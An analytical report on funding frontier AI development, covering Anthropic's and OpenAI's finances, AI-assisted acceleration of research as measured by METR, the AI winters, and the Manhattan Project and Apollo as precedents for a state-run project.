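A high valuation lets a company raise money while its existing owners give up only a small share. In November, Anthropic hoped to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At that price, selling 1% of the company would raise $14 billion, enough to pay for about four months of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending. OpenAI relies more heavily on investors. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and the first $11 billion of that round would cover its operating losses for about three months.

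Investors can also change their minds quickly. In October, some of Anthropic's current and prospective shareholders cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed some of its finances, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The loop depends on investors who can own a share of future profits and believe those profits will come.

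A government can borrow without promising anyone a profit, so it could replace this money fairly easily. It would need political agreement instead, which takes longer to win but may also last longer.

### How long each source of money lasts

A company's compute budget can be written as

compute spending = share of revenue spent on compute × revenue + outside capital spent that year

Anthropic's share was about 55% in the first half of 2026 and, judging by the nine-month totals in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, about 58% in the third quarter.

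Suppose a company has $70 billion in annual revenue and spends 60% of it, or $42 billion, on compute. It wants to triple that spending every year, roughly the pace behind the recent growth of the largest training runs. It also has $130 billion in the bank and raises $100 billion by selling shares, the most that Anthropic's listing could raise according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The company uses this $230 billion of outside capital only for compute spending that its revenue doesn't cover.

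| Source of money | Year 1 (needs $126 billion) | Year 2 (needs $378 billion) | Year 3 (needs $1,134 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat revenue | $42 billion | $42 billion | $42 billion |
| Flat revenue and outside capital | $126 billion | $188 billion | $42 billion |
| Revenue that doubles every year | $84 billion | $168 billion | $336 billion |
| Doubling revenue and outside capital | $126 billion | $356 billion | $336 billion |
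| Revenue that triples every year | $126 billion | $378 billion | $1,134 billion |
| State budget at 0.8% of GDP, no revenue | $126 billion | $256 billion | $256 billion |

Outside capital supports one full year of growth if revenue is flat, and almost two if revenue doubles. Once it is spent, compute spending can grow only as fast as sales. An Apollo-scale state budget also supports one full year of growth. Unlike investors' money, it would be renewed every year, but after that first year it would grow only as fast as the economy. Only revenue that triples can sustain the original pace.

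Revenue can't triple for very long either. After three years the company in the example would earn $1.9 trillion a year, and after five years $17 trillion, or about 14% of last year's world GDP. By then AI would already have transformed the economy. So revenue can fund perhaps three to five more years of growth at this pace, if AI keeps taking over more paid work.

The main uncertainty is whether revenue will grow fast enough to pay for compute. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Even 47% a quarter would multiply revenue 4.7-fold over a year, but growth may slow further. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. In that case, the company could fall short of the hundreds of billions of dollars a year in revenue that it needs to meet its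 compute contracts.

Forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, also look at revenue to predict AI progress. Revenue is a useful check on benchmark scores because customers pay for work they find valuable. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

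According to Todd, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so their combined revenue would grow faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company sped up. A forecast that extends this acceleration therefore assumes that Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year at a much larger size. That rate requires about 78% growth every quarter, and Anthropic's third quarter fell well short of it.

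Many firms still report that AI has had no effect on their earnings, and they may not keep paying if that continues. Anthropic's customers appear more satisfied. According to Rijo, those who had been with it for a year were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. However, five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, and many customers can cut their spending at any time. The lack of effect on many firms' earnings is consistent with this growth in spending if a small number of heavy users gain a great deal while most firms are still experimenting.

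### What developers learn from users

About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a weekly total of roughly 1.2 billion. Users ask for things that no test designer would think of, and their complaints and corrections can become training data. To use that data, a developer needs permission to keep the conversations and a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

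Companies also learn about their models' failures when customers leave. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed part of Anthropic's slower third quarter to users' dislike of three models in a row, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, at a time when OpenAI's rival model was impressive. A company sees this kind of dislike in its sales within weeks. Civil servants who must use whatever the government supplies can complain but can't switch to a competitor, so a state project would need another test of whether people found its models useful.

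It is less clear how much usage data adds to a model's abilities. Much recent progress has been on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and developers can generate such tasks in large numbers without users. Three internal models that Anthropic trained between July and October 2026 offer some evidence of progress without users, since they scored well above its public models on benchmarks before any customer had used them. Customers may still have helped, since the company could learn from their use of older models.

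Selling a model also gives competitors training data. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these probably included other AI laboratories that trained their own models on its models' answers. A state project could also train on commercial models' answers while it was behind. It could pay specialists to write examples, and put its models into hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces. It would have far fewer users than ChatGPT, but they might be more expert.

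### Demand that makes inference cheaper

A company that answers billions of questions has a strong reason to cut the cost of each answer. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because of lower prices and better efficiency. Anthropic also said it had kept its profit margins. OpenAI set the price of its new GPT-6.1 Terra at half that of two of its other models.

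More efficient inference also frees chips for research. Suppose a company uses 27% of its compute to serve paying customers and 66% for research. If each answer needed 40% less compute and demand stayed the same, about 11% of the company's chips would become available, and moving them to research would raise research compute by about a sixth. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that increase equals about one month of progress.

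Cheaper inference frees computing capacity, but lower prices bring in more customers, who use up some of it. The developer then gets revenue in place of that capacity. Cheaper inference also lets a developer run more copies of its own models as researchers, which may already be the larger benefit at Anthropic.

A state could reproduce most of this. If its project used AI systems as researchers, it would want them to run on little compute, and it could hire engineers to make them more efficient or adopt published methods. However, it wouldn't have a rival's price cut to push it to do so, and a project with plenty of chips might not bother until they ran short.

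### The chips that customers take away

Serving customers also slows research by taking up chips. Tom's Hardware estimated from Anthropic's filing how the company divided its compute.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
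| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Anthropic's research compute grew about fivefold in a year when its serving costs grew 2.3-fold, so serving customers did not crowd out research. One reason is that Anthropic could not get enough chips to meet demand. If it had served everyone who wanted to pay, research would have had a smaller share of its compute.

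A project with no users could have used all $8.95 billion of compute for research, 1.5 times as much as Anthropic did. That would have given it a one-time lead of about three months. But it would have given up $16.3 billion of revenue, enough to buy almost twice as much compute as Anthropic used in the whole period. Serving customers therefore speeds up Anthropic's development, unless chips are so scarce that extra money can't buy them.

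OpenAI's trade-off is less favourable. More than nine in ten of its weekly users pay nothing, and in August its advertising was on track to bring in only $1 billion a year. These users still give it data and public attention, but they take up chips without paying for new ones.

Products also take up staff time. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI released a model for invoice processing and data entry, a version of ChatGPT for investment banks, and tools that let companies manage their presence in ChatGPT. Such work may fund research without advancing it. Anthropic sells mainly programming tools, which its own researchers also use, so its commercial work overlaps more with its research. A state project could skip products, but it would then have to choose its targets without learning what people will pay for.

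### Models that help build their successors

To use its own models for research, a developer needs capable models, plenty of chips and people who know what to ask for, but it doesn't need to sell anything. In November 2026, METR published the best outside measurement so far of how much models help with a developer's research, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff.

Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Revenue had grown 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and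 the first half of 2026, but the extra money had not yet made training compute grow any faster.

METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the total speed-up is 1.9-fold, AI's part is about 1.7-fold. Researchers used the models mostly as assistants, and METR found little sign yet that AI had done important work alone.

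Other measures of the same effect are much larger but much less reliable. In quick polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In the third quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. When that figure was 8 times, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said it almost certainly overstated the real gain. Writing code is only part of research. If coding took half of a researcher's time, cutting that time to zero would make the researcher only twice as fast, however much code the model produced.

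Anthropic's judgement of its pace changed quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace and estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold for Opus 5.5. A later estimate for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7-fold. METR's estimate was higher, partly because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

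Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of capability improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest public model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

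Outsiders can't fully check any of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much. METR's researchers disagreed about some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on research problems with no clear answer.

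Even a 1.7-fold speed-up matters more than most of the financial effects, because it adds more than eight months of progress every year, whereas pooling the country's chips would give a state project a one-time gain of about a year. A government could use this loop as well as a company, and might use it better, since it could give every chip to research. But it would need the best models. Unless it took over a leading company, it could buy only what companies had released, and the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were still private in early November, up to four months after the company had trained them.

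Commercial pressure also pushes companies to use the loop as fully as they can. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, automating Anthropic's own research is the core of its business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. A state would probably feel similar pressure only if it had a foreign rival.

### How far ChatGPT moved investment forward

ChatGPT is the clearest case of a product that changed what investors and competitors expected, but it contributed little through sales at first. Anthropic, which later outsold OpenAI, earned only $41 million in all of 2023, so investors and the profits of older businesses paid for the first wave of new data centres.

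ChatGPT probably changed less than it seemed to. OpenAI had already funded a much larger model, GPT-4, which it trained in 2022 before releasing the chatbot. The computing power of the leading company-owned systems had been growing 2.7-fold a year since 2019. Google already had similar technology, and it or another company would probably have released a popular chatbot before long. METR noted that progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which is evidence against a large immediate boost, although a boost could have been delayed because new data centres take time to build.

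The size of the effect depends on how much later spending would otherwise have risen. Suppose that without ChatGPT the same rise had begun one year later. Spending has roughly tripled each year, so at any given date developers would have had a third of the money. Effective compute grows about tenfold a year once better chips and algorithms are included, so a threefold shortfall amounts to a delay of about six months. If progress in chips and algorithms also depended on that spending, the delay could be as long as the full year. If the rise had begun two years later, the delay would have been between one and two years.

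This calculation assumes that spending would eventually have grown just as fast without ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have mattered more by sustaining that growth when each new generation of models cost several times as much as the last and investors had little proof that anyone would pay for them. If spending had only doubled each year between late 2022 and late 2026, it would have risen 16-fold instead of 81-fold. Developers would be about ten months behind where they are, even if chips and algorithms had improved at the same rate, and they would fall further behind every year.

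A state laboratory that built the same chatbot in secret would not have set off this wave of private investment. Its officials would have seen the results, but Google would have had no rival product to respond to, and investors could not have tried the chatbot themselves.

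## The AI winters and who kept paying

Private investment in AI has surged since ChatGPT, but funding and interest fell sharply during the "AI winters" of the mid-1970s and the late 1980s to early 1990s. These winters test the claim that states lack the patience to develop AI. Government cuts caused most of the decline in the 1970s, but companies and investors played a much larger part in the second winter.

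### Public money before there was a product

Companies and a charity paid for the earliest work on AI. Claude Shannon of Bell Labs published two landmark papers on chess-playing machines in 1950. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched the field, and firms paid their own researchers to attend. Corporate interest soon cooled. IBM had done more than any other company to encourage AI, but its staff argued against broad support for the field in an internal report of about 1960, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing.

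Military funding then turned a few small projects into a discipline. The Air Force paid for most of the work on Logic Theorist, a 1956 theorem prover that many regard as the first successful AI program. In 1962 the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, opened an office for computing research, and it provided most of the country's AI funding from then until the 1990s. One DARPA project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. The office's first director, J. C. R. Licklider, told his superiors that AI would lead to better command-and-control systems, but for the first 10 to 15 years researchers at the leading universities could largely disregard immediate uses.

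No company was paying for open-ended AI research on that scale, so this period is the best evidence that a state can be patient. But the arrangement depended on a handful of officials who believed in computers and could approve grants with little scrutiny, and it ended when Congress began to examine it more closely.

### The cuts of the 1960s and 1970s

Machine translation lost its support first. American agencies had spent about $20 million on it by the mid-1960s, when ALPAC, a committee of seven scientists chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, reviewed the results. In its 1966 report, the committee was very sceptical of the progress so far and recommended more basic research on language. The government then drastically cut funding for machine translation.

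The Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which had little to do with AI, barred the Defense Department from funding basic research without a "direct and apparent" military use. Congress passed it during the Vietnam War, amid concern about military influence over universities, and repealed it the following year. But Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's largest AI programme, found that the department had already changed its policies to comply and kept the changes. Programme managers had to write more justifications and fund more development work to balance the research.

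Britain's Science Research Council asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. He concluded in his 1973 report that no part of AI had yet produced the major impact researchers had promised, and the government stopped supporting AI research at most British universities. The Pentagon set up its own panel in response, and DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, where the mobile robot Shakey had been built. But Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran DARPA's computing office, maintained that Lighthill's report had no effect in the United States.

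DARPA's own cuts came mainly under George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977. He asked every applicant what was new about the idea, how to measure success and what the milestones were. AI researchers told him his job was to give money to good people and ask no questions, and he called that irresponsible. During his tenure the computing office's budget stagnated, and its mix of research, which had been roughly 60% basic and 40% applied, almost reversed.

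The best-known cut was to speech recognition research. DARPA had begun a five-year programme in 1971 at $3 million a year, against the advice of another committee that Pierce chaired. The goal was a system that could understand 1,000 words from a limited number of speakers in a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon University's system, HARPY, came closest and may have exceeded the goal, but nobody had fully settled beforehand how to test the systems. Some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency cancelled a planned five-year continuation.

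These cuts were shallower in the United States than the word "winter" suggests. The National Research Council found that DARPA's funding for AI at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell in the years after 1969, though researchers had to show more tangible results. By 1982 the computing office's budget had recovered to $82 million. Still, the episode showed that Congress can cut a research programme because it is angry about a war, a weakness of public funding that private investment doesn't share.

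### Three state programmes of the 1980s

Governments returned to AI in the early 1980s with more money than before. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began its Fifth Generation project in 1982, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes the following year.

| Programme | What it promised | Public money | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, from 1982 | Parallel computers that reason by logic, translate and converse | A little over ¥50 billion, or $300–400 million depending on the exchange rate | Working parallel machines and trained researchers, but few commercial users |
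| Alvey Programme, Britain, from 1983 | Joint research by firms and universities to keep Britain competitive in chips, software and AI | About £200 million, with £150 million more from industry | Collaborative projects and trained staff, but few successful products |
| Strategic Computing, United States, 1983–93 | Machines that see, hear, speak and reason | $1 billion | Parallel computers, speech recognition and naval planning tools, but no general machine intelligence |

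Roland and Shiman judged that the Fifth Generation improved Japan's computing infrastructure but did not put the country ahead of the United States. Some American officials thought Japan had chosen the wrong technical approach from the start. The project lasted about a decade, longer than many venture investors would have waited. Britain cut back sooner, replacing Alvey with a much smaller national programme when its five years ended.

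DARPA's Strategic Computing programme is the clearest record of how a state behaves when a promised technology fails. *Strategic Computing*, the plan DARPA published in October 1983, proposed a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for defence. It chose three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. All three relied on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as a long list of rules. Existing systems ran about 2,000 rules at 50 to 100 rules per second, and DARPA wanted 30,000 rules at 12,000 per second.

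Speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, and the navy got a planning system that did 15 hours of staff work in 90 minutes. The pilot's assistant and the self-driving vehicle were both canceled. Computer vision could not yet turn camera data into a reliable picture of a road, and no one managed to build a general-purpose expert system.

Funding was also erratic. DARPA had planned to spend $95 million in 1985 and $150 million a year after that. It spent $68.2 million in 1985, partly because the Pentagon moved some chip research to missile defence. It asked for $142 million for 1986 but, after cuts to reduce the federal deficit, had about $104 million it could use freely. Spending peaked at $132 million in 1988 and fell below $100 million by 1990.

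The programme's goal also changed after Jack Schwartz took over the computing office in 1987. He thought AI lacked the fundamental ideas it needed and that more effort would not make up for them. He preferred to wait for promising technologies, as a surfer waits for a wave, rather than struggle towards a fixed destination. He cut funding for AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989 and put what he could into parallel computers. The programme closed on 30 June 1993, having spent almost exactly the $1 billion it had planned.

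DARPA funded the programme for ten years but gave up on machine intelligence after about five. Giving up was probably a sound decision on the evidence at the time. Some of the programme's defenders said that a single logistics program, used in the 1991 Gulf War, had repaid everything DARPA spent on AI, though they had an interest in saying so. Roland and Shiman's history is more detached. DARPA commissioned it and then withdrew its support, and they completed it without full access to the agency's records.

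### The commercial boom and the collapse of 1987

Companies discovered expert systems around 1980, after 15 years of public funding. NASA and DARPA had supported DENDRAL, a Stanford program begun in 1965 that worked out the structure of organic molecules. Its successors could help diagnose blood infections. Businesses saw expert systems as a way to keep the knowledge of skilled employees who were about to retire or lose their jobs, and start-ups formed to sell them the software.

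Other start-ups sold Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Strategic Computing encouraged the boom, because about 60% of its money went to industry and its announcement attracted venture capital. In 1984, at the annual meeting of American AI researchers, veterans of the 1970s cuts warned that business enthusiasm was out of control. They predicted that researchers' disappointment would spread to the press, and that funders would then leave.

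The Lisp machine market collapsed around 1987. Sun Microsystems and others were selling general-purpose workstations that improved quickly and cost much less, so customers no longer needed special hardware. Critics also called expert systems brittle, because a small change in knowledge or working practice could make a program useless, and companies often found these systems hard to fit into older computer systems.

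The money ran out quickly for Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two firms near Stanford that each had a DARPA contract to build an expert-system tool that would work in any field. Neither succeeded. Schwartz gave their managers and his other contractors about 15 minutes each to justify their funding, and he made it clear that neither firm would get more money for its tool once its contract ended. Teknowledge merged with another company in 1989 and left the stock market in 1993. IntelliCorp turned to building custom systems for clients. Many other start-ups closed.

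But some businesses kept using the technology. A review published in 1997 estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use and that the North American market was worth about $250 million a year. Investors had overestimated how fast the market would grow, and the firms that had borrowed or hired in expectation of that growth failed.

Federal funding held up better in the year after the crash. The National Research Council gives these figures for American government spending on AI research, in millions of dollars:

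| Type of funding | 1984 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research, DARPA | 21.6 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| Basic research, other agencies | 22.5 | 40.5 | 41.5 | 50 |
| Applied research, all agencies | 61.5 | 170.5 | 171.5 | 188 |
| Total | 105.6 | 252 | 257 | 274 |

DARPA cut its basic research funding by $8 million in 1988, while other agencies increased theirs by $8.5 million. Researchers whom DARPA turned away could apply to the National Science Foundation, the navy or the National Institutes of Health. The figures end before most of Schwartz's cuts, and the line between basic and applied research was partly political, so the figures show only that the federal government did not withdraw its funding when investors did.

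### Who paid in the lean years

Speech recognition survived because its public and private funders left at different times. After DARPA stopped paying in the mid-1970s, IBM kept a research group working on statistical methods, which predict the next word from the words before it. James and Janet Baker had developed a similar approach as students in DARPA's programme at Carnegie Mellon, and joined IBM in 1975. Four years later they left for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon because they thought IBM was too slow to sell simple products. Exxon gave up on speech recognition less than three years after that.

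The Bakers founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and kept it going with custom work, early products and government contracts. DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984 and gave Dragon a series of contracts starting in 1986. In 1997, 22 years after the Bakers finished their doctorates, the company released a program that could take dictation in continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Over those 22 years, DARPA left the field for about eight years, an oil company left for good, and IBM stayed.

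DARPA also paid for shared speech recognition tests and data, which no single company had much reason to provide. With the National Bureau of Standards, it ran annual tests in which every team worked on the same recordings. Laboratories from Britain, France and the United States took part, including AT&T's, and successful techniques spread quickly. A 1992 DARPA grant helped found the Linguistic Data Consortium, which still distributes speech and text collections to researchers. Critics thought the tests narrowed the range of methods researchers tried. But when neural networks began to beat older speech recognition methods around 2010, researchers measured the improvement partly on recordings from these programmes.

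Research on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, received even less money. The US Office of Naval Research and a private foundation funded some of the work that revived the field in the 1980s. Even Schwartz started a small programme on neural modelling while cutting other AI research. Geoffrey Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which draws on both public money and donations. In 2004, when few other funders were interested, CIFAR began giving him a few hundred thousand dollars a year for a network of researchers that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies began to compete for people with the same training.

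LeCun's earlier work shows that a company could also fund long-term research. He joined Bell Labs in 1988 and built neural networks that read handwritten digits, and by the late 1990s machines based on them read more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States. Bell Labs could afford this because its parent, AT&T, was huge and had long earned monopoly profits. After AT&T broke itself up in 1996, the work soon wound down.

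### Whether states are less patient than markets

The 1966 and 1973 reports and Heilmeier's cuts support the view that states are impatient. Each time, officials withdrew funding within about a decade of starting a programme, and some of the work they dropped later proved valuable. But IBM lost most of its interest in AI within about four years of the Dartmouth workshop, and DARPA then funded AI research for decades. Between the early 1960s and the expert-system boom, the American government was the only large funder of AI research that had no product in sight.

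Another reading is that all funders leave when promises fail. This fits the timing of the winters well, because Lighthill, DARPA's managers and the venture capitalists all complained that researchers had promised too much. It fits less well with what happened afterwards, when DARPA returned to speech recognition and funded it for another decade, while few of the investors who had lost money on Lisp machines had reason to return to AI.

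On balance, public funders kept supporting AI research longer where no product existed, but perhaps more because there were several of them than because they were patient. American agencies had separate budgets and goals, and Canada could support a line of research that others had dropped. Britain had one main funder for university AI, and a single hostile report was enough to stop most of the work there. A large company with other sources of income could do as well as any public funder. A national project that put all of a country's AI money under one office would lose the protection of having several funders. The National Research Council also used speech recognition to argue for competing approaches, since the winning methods came from statistics and not from mainstream AI. The council set out to explain the value of federal support, so it had some reason to pick examples in which that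 support worked.

It is also unclear how much the winters delayed AI. Roland and Shiman cite an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, about fifty billion times the 2 × 10⁷ or so that computers managed at the end of the 1970s. Even if the estimate for the brain is much too high, no budget of the period could have closed the gap. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, attributes the programme's mixed results to bottlenecks of this kind and suggests that many of its goals were premature. Steadier funding would probably have produced better algorithms sooner, but researchers would still have had to wait for faster chips.

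### What a new fall in funding would do

When investors pulled back from AI in 1988, the US government kept funding research, spending $274 million, or about 0.005% of GDP. The same share today would be roughly $1.7 billion, less than the combined amount Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spend on capital projects in a day. That much public money could sustain university research through another AI winter, but it could not keep frontier models growing.

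The four companies still had profitable older businesses after their shares fell in the autumn of 2026. A longer fall in share prices would mostly hurt firms that sell shares to pay for compute. But if customers' spending on AI stopped growing, the damage would spread from the laboratories to their suppliers and the suppliers' lenders.

The delay to transformative AI would depend on how long the slump lasted. If spending, which has roughly tripled each year, stayed flat for two years and then resumed its old growth, effective compute would rise elevenfold in those years instead of a hundredfold, putting developers about one year behind. If algorithmic progress slowed along with spending, the delay would be about 19 months. A fall as large as the Lisp machine collapse, with many of the firms gone, could cause a much longer delay, because spending might not return to its old growth rate.

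The data centres built during the boom would remain, and a buyer could purchase or rent them for less than they cost to build. Researchers would also be cheaper to hire. Lisp machines lost their value because better computers replaced them, but today's chips would still be useful for a few years, so a company or government that had cash then could move quickly.

It is doubtful that Washington would be that buyer. It let the AI firms of the 1980s fail, including some it had helped to create. Thinking Machines, which made parallel computers with DARPA's support, went bankrupt in 1994, and Roland and Shiman note the view that public money had shielded it from the market for too long. The first Bush administration also disliked anything that looked like choosing winners. Its chief economic adviser reportedly said that potato chips and semiconductor chips were all just chips. Yet after support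 built up among scientists, computer companies and members of Congress, the same White House accepted a high-performance computing programme and asked Congress for $638 million in 1992.

The politics are different now, as the government's stake in Intel shows. A large failure could also threaten bondholders and the military's suppliers, giving officials reasons to act unrelated to reaching advanced AI. They would most likely protect chip production, defence contracts and the financial system. Replacing private research spending would be a much bigger step, since even a low estimate puts it at about $118 billion a year, more than 20 times the total commitments to the Genesis Mission. Tax revenue would probably be falling when Congress had to vote on it, and members who want to halt data-centre construction might welcome the slump.

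The exception would be a government that already wanted a national project. In a slump, it could buy computers and hire staff without seizing anything, and the owners might be glad to sell. It would then have the hardware that private investors had paid for, but it would have to fund the next generation itself.

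## What the Manhattan Project and Apollo show about speed

A government that had to fund the next generation of AI itself would look for precedents in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. In both cases, the US government achieved within a few years a goal that no company was pursuing.

### How the bomb project saved time

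German chemists split uranium in December 1938, and American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945. Progress over those 79 months was uneven. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, reports that private foundations paid for most of the American research on uranium in 1939 and 1940. The first federal money, in February 1940, was $6,000. As late as May 1941, an expert committee told the government not to expect a bomb before 1945.

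A British report changed officials' minds in July 1941. It estimated that 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, would make a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry, and that the work would take about two years. An American committee then estimated that a bomb would need 2 to 100 kilograms, which would cost $50–100 million to separate. President Roosevelt approved the full project on 28 December 1942, four years after the discovery of fission in Germany. The Trinity test came two and a half years later.

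The hardest part of the Manhattan Project was making the explosive material. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts total spending through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. About 80% went to the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and only 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

In May 1942 the Manhattan Project's scientific leaders had four possible ways to make fissile material and couldn't tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November they dropped the centrifuge because the test machines kept breaking. They took the other three straight from the laboratory to full-scale factories, without the usual pilot plants. On 1 December 1942 General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The first self-sustaining chain reaction, which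 showed that a reactor could work, took place in Chicago the next day.

Skipping the pilot plants led to serious setbacks. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, magnets in the first uranium plant short-circuited, and Groves shut it down in December 1943. Its first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A second plant stood unfinished because nobody could make a good enough filter. Los Alamos then discovered that plutonium from reactors would not work in its simplest bomb design and had to develop a much harder one. The project survived each failure because it had another route to a bomb.

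One of the Manhattan Project's methods for enriching uranium, thermal diffusion, came from outside the project. Its leaders had twice passed over the method, but the Navy kept paying the physicist Philip Abelson to develop it. When the other uranium plants were in trouble in 1944, Groves gave a contractor 90 days to copy Abelson's 100-column plant on a larger scale at Oak Ridge, with 2,142 columns. If the Army had controlled all the country's nuclear research, it might have had nothing to copy. The project also abandoned the centrifuge, which later became the standard way to enrich uranium. Groves needed the method that would work soonest, which wasn't the best one in the long run.

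Groves also had first claim on scarce supplies. Within two days of taking command, he obtained a higher priority rating for materials. When the uranium plant's magnets needed more copper than the war economy could spare, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. Gosling writes that Oak Ridge used a seventh of the nation's electricity, but the records Wellerstein cites show a figure closer to 0.9%.

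Private companies built and ran almost everything in the Manhattan Project. DuPont's managers were reluctant and thought large-scale plutonium production by 1945 was unlikely even if the chain reaction worked. The company eventually took the job for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, partly because senators had accused it of profiteering from the First World War. Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and General Electric also had large roles. The state set the goal, supplied the money and carried the risk of failure.

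### How Apollo met its deadline

President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 did so in July 1969. Kennedy had chosen the goal partly because it was achievable. After the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit in April 1961, he asked his advisers for a space project the United States could win. Rocket engineers thought a Moon landing was far enough off that the Soviet lead would not matter, and work on the huge engines it would need had begun in the late 1950s.

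NASA, the US space agency, spent most of Apollo's money on contracts with companies. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of the Saturn V rocket, and Grumman built the lander. About 400,000 people worked on the programme at its height.

George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed flights, saved time by changing how engineers tested the Saturn V rocket. They had expected to fly the first stage alone, with dummy stages on top, and to add one working stage at a time. In 1963 Mueller told them to fly the complete rocket from the start. The first Saturn V flew in November 1967 with every stage working. The second had serious engine trouble, but NASA put astronauts on the third and sent them around the Moon. The sixth carried the astronauts who made the first Moon landing.

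Apollo's pace contributed to a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, and NASA did not fly another crew for more than 20 months.

Apollo's budget fell from about $3.0 billion in 1966 to about $2.0 billion in 1969, the year of the landing. NASA still met the deadline because it had already paid for most of the development, but it stopped ordering Saturn V rockets and later cancelled the last three planned landings. A crash programme, in which a state uses money, parallel attempts and legal priority to speed up development, can apparently survive a few years of reduced political support if most of the cost comes early. Frontier AI costs have instead risen over time, with each generation of models costing several times as much as the last.

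### Whether private money would have done the same

No company could have sold an atomic bomb to anyone but a government. Private foundations would probably have continued to fund nuclear physics, and companies might eventually have built reactors for electricity, but neither had a reason to spend $1 billion on separating uranium. Every country that has built a bomb did so through a state programme.

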